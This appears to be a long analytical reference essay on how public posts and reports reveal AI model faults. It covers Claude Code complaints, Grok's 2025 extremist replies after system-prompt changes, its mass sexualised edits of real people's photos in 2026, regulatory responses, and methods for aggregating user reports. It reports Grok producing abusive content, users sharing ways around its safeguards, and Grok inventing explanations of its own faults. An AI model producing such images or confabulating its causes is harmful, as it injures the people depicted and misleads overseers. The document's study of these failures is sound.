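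Claude Code had been having real problems when BridgeMind posted one of the most widely shared "proofs" of its decline, but none of the three known faults was active at the time. Anthropic had fixed the clearing bug two days earlier and didn't add the length limit until four days later.

Complaints about Claude continued after these repairs. In September 2026 the Hacker News user de6u99er, in *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?*, suspected that Anthropic was cutting costs or that safety filters were silently passing requests to cheaper models. After the hidden limits on Fable 5, that suspicion was no longer far-fetched. But the people who replied didn't agree on a date or a cause. One thought Claude got worse just before each new release, and another thought it got worse a week or two after. A third said Claude was working better than ever, and had traced an earlier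 decline to conflicting instructions in their own files.

### Formats that could show a decline

For an intermittent fault, a shared prompt with dated outputs is much better evidence than a screenshot. The user runs a small set of prompts many times while the model seems to be working well, and saves the outputs. If the model later seems worse, the user runs the prompts again and publishes them with both sets of outputs, so that other people can run them too. Saving the outputs guards against habituation, because the comparison doesn't depend on memory, and running each prompt many times guards against mistaking a few unlucky outputs for a decline.

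The report also needs to include the time, the model, the program version, the settings and the route the user took to reach the model. In August 2025, these details would have shown that people using Claude through Google's cloud had almost no trouble, which would have pointed to Anthropic's own servers. In spring 2026, they would have distinguished people affected by the effort setting from those affected by the clearing bug. Companies could make this easier by attaching to each answer a code that identifies the hardware and settings that produced it.

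Even careful tests can miss a fault if they don't resemble ordinary use. The 2026 problems affected Claude Code but not the API, so testing fixed prompts through the API would not have revealed them. Short tests inside Claude Code would also have missed the clearing bug unless the tester had paused for an hour partway through. Logs of real work, like Laurenzo's, can reveal such faults, but they are harder to interpret because the work changes from week to week. Many developers also can't publish their employers' code.

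## Grok on X, where the model answers and is criticised in public, 2025–2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, the social network Musk also owns. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, explains that this account replies with an AI-written post whenever somebody tags it. Everyone reading the thread can see the answer and criticise it in the next post. Grok's mistakes are therefore often public from the start, whereas users had to post logs or examples before anyone else could see that Claude Code had got worse.

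Grok replies to people publicly on X, so one owner controls the model, the place where people complain about it and the record of what it wrote. The public replies helped critics catch offensive answers within hours in 2025, but around January 2026 they also helped people use Grok to humiliate others in front of an audience.

### Offensive replies in May and July 2025

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to dozens of posts with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users spotted the fault, which lasted several hours. They could see that the replies were off-topic without knowing anything about South Africa.

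xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that someone had made to Grok's system prompt early that morning. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI didn't reveal the wording of the May change or who had made it. Grok itself wrote that its prompt told it to accept the claim as real, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a language model can invent such an explanation. People can question Grok in public about its own faults, but its answers are poor evidence of the cause.

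xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter reviews of prompt edits and a team to look for bad answers around the clock. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the first published prompts included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical". Readers who thought this encouraged conspiracy theories could now object to the exact wording.

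Late on 7 July, xAI updated code that affected how Grok interpreted posts, and the update brought back old instructions. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, these instructions made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later (ARY News, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, 2025), so critics then needed screenshots of them.

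Under those instructions, Grok's input included the thread in which people were criticising it. Someone who tagged Grok to expose its extremism could therefore prompt another extremist reply, and a hostile thread could make the next answer worse. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that Musk blamed the model for being "too compliant to user prompts". xAI paused the replies, removed the old code and published a new prompt.

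xAI's apology for Grok's antisemitic posts, published on Grok's own account, thanked X users whose feedback had helped to identify the abuse. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces the statement. Unsolicited posts therefore seem to have helped xAI recognise the problem.

The apology doesn't show that comments on the published prompts changed anything. Showing this would require matching a GitHub comment with a later edit. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that the company reversed prompt changes in July, but the offensive replies also gave it a reason to do so. The published prompts don't include the surrounding code, where xAI located the fault.

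Poland took Grok's remarks about its politicians to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some content after Grok insulted President Erdogan, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. But xAI had paused the replies within a day of the update, so the public posts and the attention they attracted probably influenced that decision more than the governments' actions did.

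### Sexualised edits of real people's photographs

The second episode had an early warning in May 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in public replies on X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) lists the report in its bibliography. On 29 December X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many used it to remove clothing from pictures of women and children or to put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results.

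Several groups tried to measure the scale. The campaign group AI Forensics published an early study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) covered nine days. CCDH, the campaign group that had tested OpenAI's reporting form, extrapolated from a random sample. The Guardian described a smaller study, by a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin, of what people had asked for.

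| Study | What it examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | About 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women |
| The New York Times | 4.4 million images over nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 of the 4.6 million images made from 29 December to 9 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in total, including about 23,000 of children |
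| Trinity College Dublin researcher | About 500 posts | Nearly three quarters asked for images of real women or minors, without their consent, with clothing removed or added |

These figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. "Minimal attire" can include an ordinary beach photograph, and CCDH counted images of men as well as women. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH didn't assess whether the people shown had consented. The Dublin study addressed consent more directly, but its sample was very small.

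Sampling error in CCDH's total of 3 million is only about 30,000 either way. Its estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images, 0.5% of the 20,000 sampled. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500, which would be appalling even at the low end, and the AI-assisted method that judged the images may also have made mistakes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the estimate as a minimum, referring to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

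### Why ratings could not carry the complaint

The person who could rate an image Grok made was often the abuser who had asked for it and received what he wanted. A company that trained an image model on his rating would reward the model for harming someone else.

Some of the people in the photographs were women who had posted pictures of themselves on X and then found strangers in the replies asking Grok to undress them. These women hadn't asked Grok for anything. Others may have had no account, such as a child whose classmate uploaded a photograph. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes an edit of a photograph of a woman whom an immigration agent had just killed in Minneapolis. She couldn't object, and if her family or a horrified stranger had given the picture a product rating, Grok's makers wouldn't have recognised the rating as a complaint from her.

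Someone who saw an altered picture of herself could report the post or protest in the thread. X first treated such pictures as misconduct by individual users. In a statement quoted by TechSpot, it promised to remove illegal material, suspend accounts, and punish people who prompted Grok for such material as if they had uploaded it.

This approach could remove a picture, but it didn't stop Grok from making another. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's average rate of 190 sexualised images a minute. If checking each one took a minute, X would have needed 190 people working without a break to keep up. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

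Public use also spread the harm. The Dublin researcher found users coaching one another on their requests and suggesting variations on the results. Each reply from Grok showed onlookers that the tool would comply, and requests surged after a post by Musk, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Apps that undress people in photographs already existed, but they did not post the results on a large social network by default.

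For the same reason, critics couldn't safely copy the method that had exposed Twitter's photo-cropping model. Anyone could repeat that test harmlessly with another pair of faces, but repeating the Grok test with a stranger's photograph would have been another act of abuse, and sharing the result as evidence would have shown the victim to more people. Researchers instead counted images that Grok had already posted. This required large collections of data from X, which the platform could make harder to obtain. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images on the site, a problem that went well beyond Grok.

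### What xAI and X changed

On 9 January 2026, X limited the editing feature to paying users. This probably reduced the number of people who could make the images, but it did not make them less humiliating for the women whose photographs strangers altered.

X went further on 14 January. Radio Royal's *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation ongoing* quotes X's announcement that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This applied to everyone, including subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images were illegal. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* reports that the editing limit covered the public @Grok account worldwide.

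These limits left gaps. Engadget noted that Grok's standalone app reportedly still undressed people in photographs after 14 January. Telegram users exchanged tips for getting round Grok's safeguards. Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users told it that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

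It is harder to tell how much the restrictions reduced the abuse, because the counts by Bouchaud, The New York Times and CCDH mostly cover the period before the restrictions. A reporter's success in getting past the safeguards shows that they can fail, but not how often they do.

| Date | Response | Level of change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Corrected the altered prompt, then promised to publish prompts and review edits | 1 for the correction, 5 for the promise |
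| July 2025 | Removed old code and wrote a new prompt | 1 for the code, 2 for the prompt |
| 9 January 2026 | Limited image editing to paying users | 2 |
| 14 January 2026 | Barred the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing and blocked some image generation by location | Probably 5 for the bar, 2 for the location blocks |

The promise to publish prompts counts as level 5 because it set a new rule, although the rule governs xAI's staff and not what Grok may write. The January ban is harder to classify. X described it as a technical measure, which would make it a change of setting, but it also reversed a decision about what people could use Grok to do. The classification does not depend on how well X enforced the ban.

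### From X to the regulators

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting people. X limited the feature to paying users that Friday. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X announced wider restrictions two days later. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, helped prompt the investigation, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). Musk accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech.

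This order of events suggests that regulators influenced the restrictions more directly than angry posts did. Authorities in France, India, Malaysia, Brazil and Australia were investigating as well as Ofcom. But regulators relied on what others had made public. Ofcom said it was acting on "widespread reports", which came from journalists, researchers, charities and people on X. The posts made the abuse visible, the press and campaign groups established its scale, and regulators attached legal consequences to it. In May 2025, reporting alone had not led to these limits, though the abuse was probably also much less common then.

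Commercial pressure is harder to detect. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases it can also ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers withdraw from a site. That threat may have concerned X in January, though Ofcom had not yet reached that stage. AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the European Commission was pressing Apple, Google and Meta over such tools in December 2026, which was too late to explain the January restrictions.

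The UK investigation started quickly but then slowed, and in October 2026 Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still contained no finding on whether X had broken the law. Ofcom had discovered that some users could reach pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this fault, which wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. Grok's public replies had brought it within Ofcom's reach, but according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the regulator couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because the law didn't cover images made in a private exchange with a chatbot.

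On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation covers, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's features before adding them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". As of early December, the Commission had not reached a decision.

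### The EU ban

Members of the European Parliament began pushing for a ban on "nudification" apps in mid-January, Eunews reports. They could move quickly because they could add the ban to amendments to the EU's AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the scandal. Michael McNamara, one of the members leading the negotiations, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law". Parliament and the EU's member governments reached a political agreement on 7 May, and the ban applied from 2 December.

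Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the new text, which forbids supplying or using AI systems to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also forbids systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general chatbot such as Grok can therefore fall under the ban even if it is not advertised as an undressing app.

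The wording may not cover some of what people objected to in January. An edit that puts a woman in a bikini can humiliate her without showing her intimate parts or a sexual act, and whether it is legal will depend on how authorities interpret those terms. X's own rule against "revealing clothing" is broader here, but it applies only to edits made by the Grok account.

Enforcement also looks weak so far. A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. Just before it began, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper way to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). A few days of evidence can't show whether the ban will work.

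### Whether a public formed because institutions failed

The expectation that publics form where feedback channels fail fits this episode well, particularly for people who weren't using Grok. They could ask X to remove a post, but they couldn't use a rating or post report to demand that Grok stop doing this to anyone. Hirschman's option of exit, in which an unhappy customer takes her money elsewhere, wouldn't have solved the problem either, because a stranger could still give Grok a photograph of a woman who had deleted her X account.

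McNamara and Vergnolle disagree about which institution failed. McNamara saw a gap in the law, whereas Vergnolle argues that X already had duties under the Digital Services Act and that Europe may need to enforce its rules more than it needs new ones. Marres's theory is hard to test here because it fits both accounts: an issue remains unsettled whether a rule is missing or unenforced. The more specific evidence is that the complaint moved from X, which first blamed individual users, to bodies that could question the design of the service.

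Organisations that existed long before the scandal collected the data and approached the authorities. The people depicted didn't pursue the matter alone. They were scattered, and many had good reason not to draw more attention to the images. The organisations' role supports the critics of Marres who argue that lasting organisations matter more than publics that gather around one event.

Grok also brought together another group of strangers, the users who taught one another how to produce the images. They shared a device, learned from each other's results and acted in public. For some of them, tagging Grok was both entertainment and abuse, and it also advertised the tool to everyone in the thread, which makes it an ugly case of co-articulation. They were not an issue public, because they were causing the harm rather than trying to settle it. But Marres's account of how objects and formats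 organise participation describes them as well as it describes the people who objected. Judging between the two groups requires a principle about consent, which the theory doesn't supply.

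## Whether public posts are good evidence for a lab

One good post can show a lab that a fault exists. Anthropic, for instance, credited people who posted reproducible examples with helping it repair Claude Code in spring 2026. Posts are much weaker evidence of how many people a fault affects, because those who post are a small and unusual share of those affected, and the platform influences which posts others see and copy.

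### Issue mapping and digital bias

Marres worked on this problem well before ChatGPT, when she helped to develop issue mapping, which uses data such as links, hashtags and replies to trace who is taking part in a dispute and what they think it is about. *Why Map Issues?* (Marres, 2015) discusses the method's main difficulty, digital bias, which means that search engines and social networks influence the disputes that researchers use them to study. If a hashtag about a chatbot suddenly grows, more people may have run into the problem, or X may have started showing the hashtag to more people. An analyst has to ask whether the issue or the platform caused the pattern, and often both did.

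*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of complaints about ChatGPT from around the same time. In April 2025, posts about its flattery spread on X, where likes and reposts worked as a rough vote, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Reddit threads about people who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT did not lead to similarly quick action. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that Reddit, where people mostly told individual stories, made a pattern harder to see. They also accept the simpler explanation that a rollback could fix the sudden flattery but not the delusions.

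Marres thinks that researchers who treat the platform's influence as noise and try to remove it, for example by deleting duplicates, can also remove part of the dispute. Her example is a United Nations telecommunications conference in Dubai in December 2012, which met behind closed doors and excluded civil society organisations. People leaked documents because the meeting was closed, so the leaks were part of the dispute, even though the prominent Twitter hashtags about them looked like the usual online campaigning.

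The same choice arises with the photographs Grok altered. Someone estimating how many images Grok made should count each image once, however many people reposted it, but a study of the harm to the women in the photographs should keep the reposts, because public humiliation was part of that harm.

Marres doesn't trust the platform's own measures either. In the Dubai study, she and her colleagues collected 108,781 tweets and looked at which hashtags appeared together in the same tweet. They didn't rank hashtags by frequency, because a burst of retweets, often automated, can easily push a single hashtag up a ranking. They also asked activists and experts in internet governance which issues mattered, and got a very different list. Many of the Twitter terms were names of online campaigns, while the experts named substantive issues. One person who had been in Dubai with the US delegation replied,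 "I don't see much connection between this analysis and what actually happened".

A lab could copy both safeguards with little effort. If users complain on X that a model forgets instructions, staff can check whether the same complaint appears on GitHub and in support messages, and ask a few people who use the model all day whether they recognise it. If the complaint turns up in these other places too, X's ranking is a less likely explanation for its prominence, though this isn't proof of a real problem, since people copy complaints from one site to another.

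### Why counting posts doesn't count people

Suppose that *N* people use a model and a fault affects a share *f* of them. A share *p* of those affected post about it. A share *b* of everyone else posts the same complaint anyway, perhaps because they are joking, mistaken or repeating what they have read. If each person posts once at most, the expected number of posts is:

*N*(*fp* + (1 − *f*)*b*)

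The table applies this to two invented faults in a model with a million users, with *b* at 0.01%.

| | Severe fault | Mild fault |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10,000 (*f* = 1%) | 200,000 (*f* = 20%) |
| Share of them who post (*p*) | 2% | 0.05% |
| Posts from people affected | 200 | 100 |
| Posts from everyone else | 99 | 80 |
| Total posts | 299 | 180 |

The mild fault affects 20 times as many people as the severe one but produces fewer posts. About a third of the posts about the severe fault come from people who aren't affected by it. There would be 100 posts even if the model had no fault.

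A lab has to work in the other direction, estimating how many people are affected from the number of posts. A team that sees 299 posts and assumes that 2% of affected users post will conclude that the fault affects 1% of users. If only 0.05% of them post, the fault affects about half of users. The team can't tell from the posts alone which posting rate is right. The rate can also change while the fault stays the same. If one complaint about the severe fault goes viral and *p* doubles to 4%, the count rises to 499 even though no one new is affected.

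Labs can still learn something by comparing groups. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) work out what reports of harm can show when nobody knows exactly how readily people report. Suppose Welsh speakers make up 1% of a chatbot's users but send 1.75% of the reports about it. If they send at most 25% more reports than the average user for the same amount of harm, their risk of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, times the average. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, this method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem. But somebody has to justify the 25%, and a lab can make the difference disappear by picking a higher figure.

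*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) estimates how readily residents report problems to their city government. It uses repeated reports of the same pothole or fallen tree, so it needs no separate count of all the potholes. The method requires an incident that many people can come across, and each of them has to report it independently. Other people can't come across a private conversation with ChatGPT. They can come across Grok's public replies on X, but people who have already read the complaints underneath are not reporting independently.

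### What three years of Reddit posts reveal

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how posting differs from use. It analyses 137,154 posts written on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in that time, yet the forum did not get busier as its membership grew, and the share of posts about uses such as programming and role-playing games fell. Some of these discussions had probably moved to specialist forums, and people had less reason to post about something that no longer surprised them.

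In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, there were about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125. Dai, Garcia and colleagues counted 1,332 posts that complained about the change, and at least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers had found that only about 2% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Dai, Garcia and colleagues see the gap as some evidence of how much the change affected people who used ChatGPT this way.

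That is a reasonable reading, but the two percentages measure different things. A person who talks to ChatGPT about her loneliness once a week and about spreadsheets every day sends mostly spreadsheet messages, so emotional users may be much more than 2% of users. They may also be more likely to post. If they were 2% of users, they would have to be more than 20 times as likely as others to complain about the same harm for that alone to explain the gap. Usage figures alone would have given OpenAI little warning of the reaction, but relying only on the posts would have led it to overestimate how common emotional use was.

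Posts are more useful for noticing that something is changing. Dai, Garcia and colleagues built a monitoring method that learns the recurring topics on the forum and raises an alert when a chosen topic takes up a clearly larger share of posts than before. It relearns the topics when the old ones no longer describe new posts well. When they ran it on past data, it raised an alert about the use of ChatGPT for therapy on 29 October 2024, almost six months before the flattery episode.

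The date is impressive, but the researchers chose therapy as a topic to watch because they already knew it had turned out to matter. Staff in 2024 would have had to choose it without that knowledge. The method also depended on good descriptions of the topics, and it never raised an alert about therapy when it used the topics it had learned by March 2023. An alert would at most have given OpenAI a reason to start asking questions. It would not have shown that anyone was being harmed, and about a fifth of the posts about therapy described ChatGPT helping someone.

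### Eight accounts per million users

The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows that a simple ratio can mislead. Wu found that 6,270 accounts posted under #keep4o in eight months. Sam Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million in October 2025, so about eight accounts posted for every million users. The campaign attracted worldwide press coverage but involved a tiny share of users, at least on X. Each account wrote almost ten posts on average, whereas most people on the Reddit forum posted only once. Counting posts instead of accounts would therefore have made the campaign look about ten times larger.

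The posting rate of eight users in a million doesn't measure how many wanted to keep GPT-4o. Wu's collection covers one hashtag on one platform, and it leaves out replies, reposts, and posts that users had deleted or made private before Wu collected the data. Many ChatGPT users have no account on X, and many who do would never join a campaign. OpenAI's figure for daily use of GPT-4o is 0.1% of users, or 1,000 in a million, which is more than 100 times the posting rate. Some of those users may not have minded losing it. Without a survey of people who had used GPT-4o, nobody can say where between eight and 1,000 the right figure lies, or whether it is above 1,000 because free users couldn't choose the model.

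### Fake posts and missing people

The formula assumes that a person wrote each post. In August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a new logo without the old man from its previous one. It dropped the new logo about a week later, after a social media backlash and a fall in its share price. Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025) quotes the company's statement: "We said we would listen, and we have". But Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* reports that the firm PeakMetrics analyzed about 1,000 posts that had called for a boycott in the first 24 hours and flagged 49% of them as probably automated.

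Bot detectors make mistakes, and the other half of the posts may well have come from angry customers. The company may also have worried more about the fall in its share price than about the posts. Still, Cracker Barrel could not have learned what its customers wanted by removing the suspected bots' posts, because people who don't mind a new logo rarely post about it.

Fake posts also make it easier to dismiss real ones. *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025) reports that Altman assumed a Reddit thread praising Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was "all fake/bots", even though he knew Codex was growing quickly. Among his reasons were that real people had picked up the habits of chatbot prose and that other companies had "astroturfed" OpenAI, meaning they had run campaigns disguised as the views of ordinary users. If staff discard posts that sound like a chatbot, they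 may also discard posts by people who used one to help them write in a second language.

Who wrote a post matters much less when it contains a prompt that staff can run. If a rival's bot posts a prompt that makes a model recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, the model still has that fault. The poster's identity matters mainly when staff want to know how many people care about the problem.

Filtering public posts cannot add the views of people who never posted. Reddit's users, for example, are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Language gaps can also hide the people who are worst affected. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation asked people to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues, the study found that YouTube's recommendations affected non-English speakers most seriously. A team that read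 only English complaints would have missed much of that problem.

Some systems for reporting a problem exclude the people who have it. Marres and colleagues describe a Christmas fair in London where visitors could report lost property, even a lost phone, only by scanning a code with a phone. Rating buttons similarly miss women whose photographs Grok altered for other users, and people who believe a chatbot's flattery and so see no problem to report.

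If a company responds to whoever posts most, it will favour people with free time, large followings and an interest in its products. It may also swing back and forth between groups, as Anthropic did over Claude Code's default effort. Both groups had a fair complaint, but Anthropic could have asked a random sample of users whether they preferred a longer wait or a worse answer before changing the default for everybody.

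### Whether listening exploits critics

A company that gets better at reading complaints also gets better at using the unpaid work of the people who write them. Marres and colleagues warn about this as "resourcification". On this view, a lab that follows the advice in this section might just exploit its critics more efficiently.

The objection is right that critics do the work, but that isn't a reason for the company to stop listening. If it did, their work would achieve nothing. People whose chatbot invents medicine doses benefit when the company uses their complaint to correct the chatbot, even if the company benefits too.

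Some people have gained more by collecting the evidence themselves. FairFare, a system Dai, Raji and colleagues discuss, gathered pay data from ride-hailing drivers, so nobody had to wait for the companies to interpret it. The results confirmed what many drivers had suspected about their pay, helped them organise and contributed to new legislation.

It therefore matters whether critics get what they asked for and whether they can use the results. Developers who reported faults in Claude Code worked unpaid but got a better tool back. People who explained what they loved about GPT-4o helped OpenAI to retire it, which looks much more like exploitation. Paying for reports would help a little, but it may also attract made-up ones, and it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the company shouldn't offer the product at all.

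### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues think it was partly luck that OpenAI noticed the flattery in April 2025, because absurd praise is funny and easy to share. A fault that affects a few people in a dull way might never spread. They propose aggregated individual reporting, a permanent system for collecting people's experiences of one AI system and analysing them together. It works in four steps:

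1. The organisation that runs it decides which AI system it covers and who can report. For ChatGPT, this might include users' families as well as users.
2. People send in a report when they think something has gone wrong. They might attach the conversation and explain the problem in their own words.
3. The organisation looks for patterns as reports arrive, for example by grouping similar descriptions or testing whether one group of people reports more harm than expected.
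4. Certain patterns lead to action. If many people report dangerous flattery after a new release, OpenAI might roll the model back and investigate why its tests missed the problem.

The third and fourth steps distinguish this from an ordinary complaints form. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. Academics have found worrying patterns by studying the complaints together, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement that came from them. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects, by contrast, exists to find such patterns. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Analysis of the combined reports helped to show that the added risk appeared to fall mainly on younger men, which no single report could have shown.

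A company that runs such a system for its own model knows the date of every update and can change the model, but it can also keep the findings secret or do nothing about them. A charity or a regulator would be more independent, but it would know less and would have to rely on publicity or the law. Outside projects also tend to run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists. An organisation that uses another company's model is a middle option. A hospital, for instance, can collect doctors' reports about software that writes up their appointments, then press the supplier to fix it or tell staff when not to rely on it.

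*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the designers of an official reporting system would need to decide which events count, what a report should contain, who is required or allowed to report, and who receives the results. Deciding which events count is another case of codification. If the form covers only "safety incidents", people who have lost a model they depend on will again have nowhere to report the loss.

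Dai, Raji and colleagues admit that reports could be biased, people might organise to flood the system, and those affected may never hear of it. Although an official form doesn't remove the unknowns in the formula, it can make reporting easier, which raises *p*, and staff can check a random selection of reports to estimate how many are mistaken. Neither is easy with posts on X. When Dai, Raji and colleagues wrote, they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so its benefits remain largely untested.

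### The Shape-shifter

Even careful counting of reports doesn't establish what a dispute is about. Marres helped design a way for people to work this out together. *The Shape-Shifter* (Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in London in March 2023 with 35 people from universities, government, industry, campaign groups and the arts. Each table worked on one dispute about AI, such as the use of the COMPAS software in American courts to predict who would reoffend, or an agreement that gave Google DeepMind access to British hospital data.

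The groups judged their dispute on five scales:

| Scale | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Minor issue | Major harm |
| Participation | Experts | The public |
| Situatedness | Local | Global |
| Power | Few people responsible | Many |
| Solvability | Easy | Hard |

Each participant first cut a strip of cardboard to a length that showed their position on the scale, wrote a reason on it and pushed it onto a nail. The group then discussed the differences and cut one thicker strip for each scale to show its shared view. Finally, participants used plasticine to build the dispute as they thought it ought to be, with paper flags to explain their choices.

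All five groups concluded that a few organisations held the power, but they were less willing to give a single answer on other points. One group bent its cardboard into a horseshoe to show that its dispute was both local and global. People at the COMPAS table had a strip cut into tiny pieces to represent the people the dispute had excluded. Some participants objected to the scales, because a dispute that starts among experts and later reaches the public has no single position between the two.

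The organisers treat this resistance as a useful result because it showed what the scales had left out, though a product team might find it frustrating. They deliberately defined the scales loosely, so nobody should average the lengths of the strips or compare scores between workshops. The participants were experts in a broad sense, and the workshop didn't test whether the method works with people a system has harmed. No company had to act on the results.

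The last stage could still help a lab with a problem that ratings and surveys handle badly. If OpenAI had invited people who depended on GPT-4o to judge the dispute over it, some might have seen the problem as one of power rather than the model's personality. They could then have developed an alternative, such as a rule requiring notice or an independent archive. OpenAI could still have refused, but it would have found it harder to treat the complaint as a request for a warmer tone.

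### A procedure a lab could follow

These methods can be combined into a five-step procedure. The procedure is this reference's own proposal, and no lab has tested it as a whole. The example uses the imaginary user in Cardiff who complained that a chatbot had been answering her Welsh messages in English since Tuesday. The figures are also invented.

1. Detect the complaint. Staff search several platforms and the company's own channels, in more than one language, and look for changes in what people complain about instead of ranking topics by volume. They open a record for the Welsh complaint and link later reports to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends numbering reports in this way. It also recommends asking at first only for what a person can reasonably provide, and marking each detail as known, estimated or unknown. The user knows what the chatbot answered and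 when. She can only guess why.

2. Reproduce it. Staff run 300 Welsh prompts several times each on the current version and on last week's, through the same app that she used. If nothing goes wrong, they ask her for the time and settings before closing the case, because a fault may affect only some servers or appear only after a long pause. They don't need to know whether she is popular, polite or even a real person.

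3. Estimate how common it is. Staff take a random sample of 2,000 recent Welsh conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and find that 120 contain an unwanted switch to English. That is 6%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The same check on conversations from before Tuesday shows whether the rate has risen. Averaged over all the chatbot's users, the fault would be almost invisible, so the figure for Welsh speakers is the one that matters. When a model may be harming people who don't use it, as Grok did, staff need to sample what it produces instead of asking its users. And if the possible harm is grave, the company should suspend the feature first and measure afterwards.

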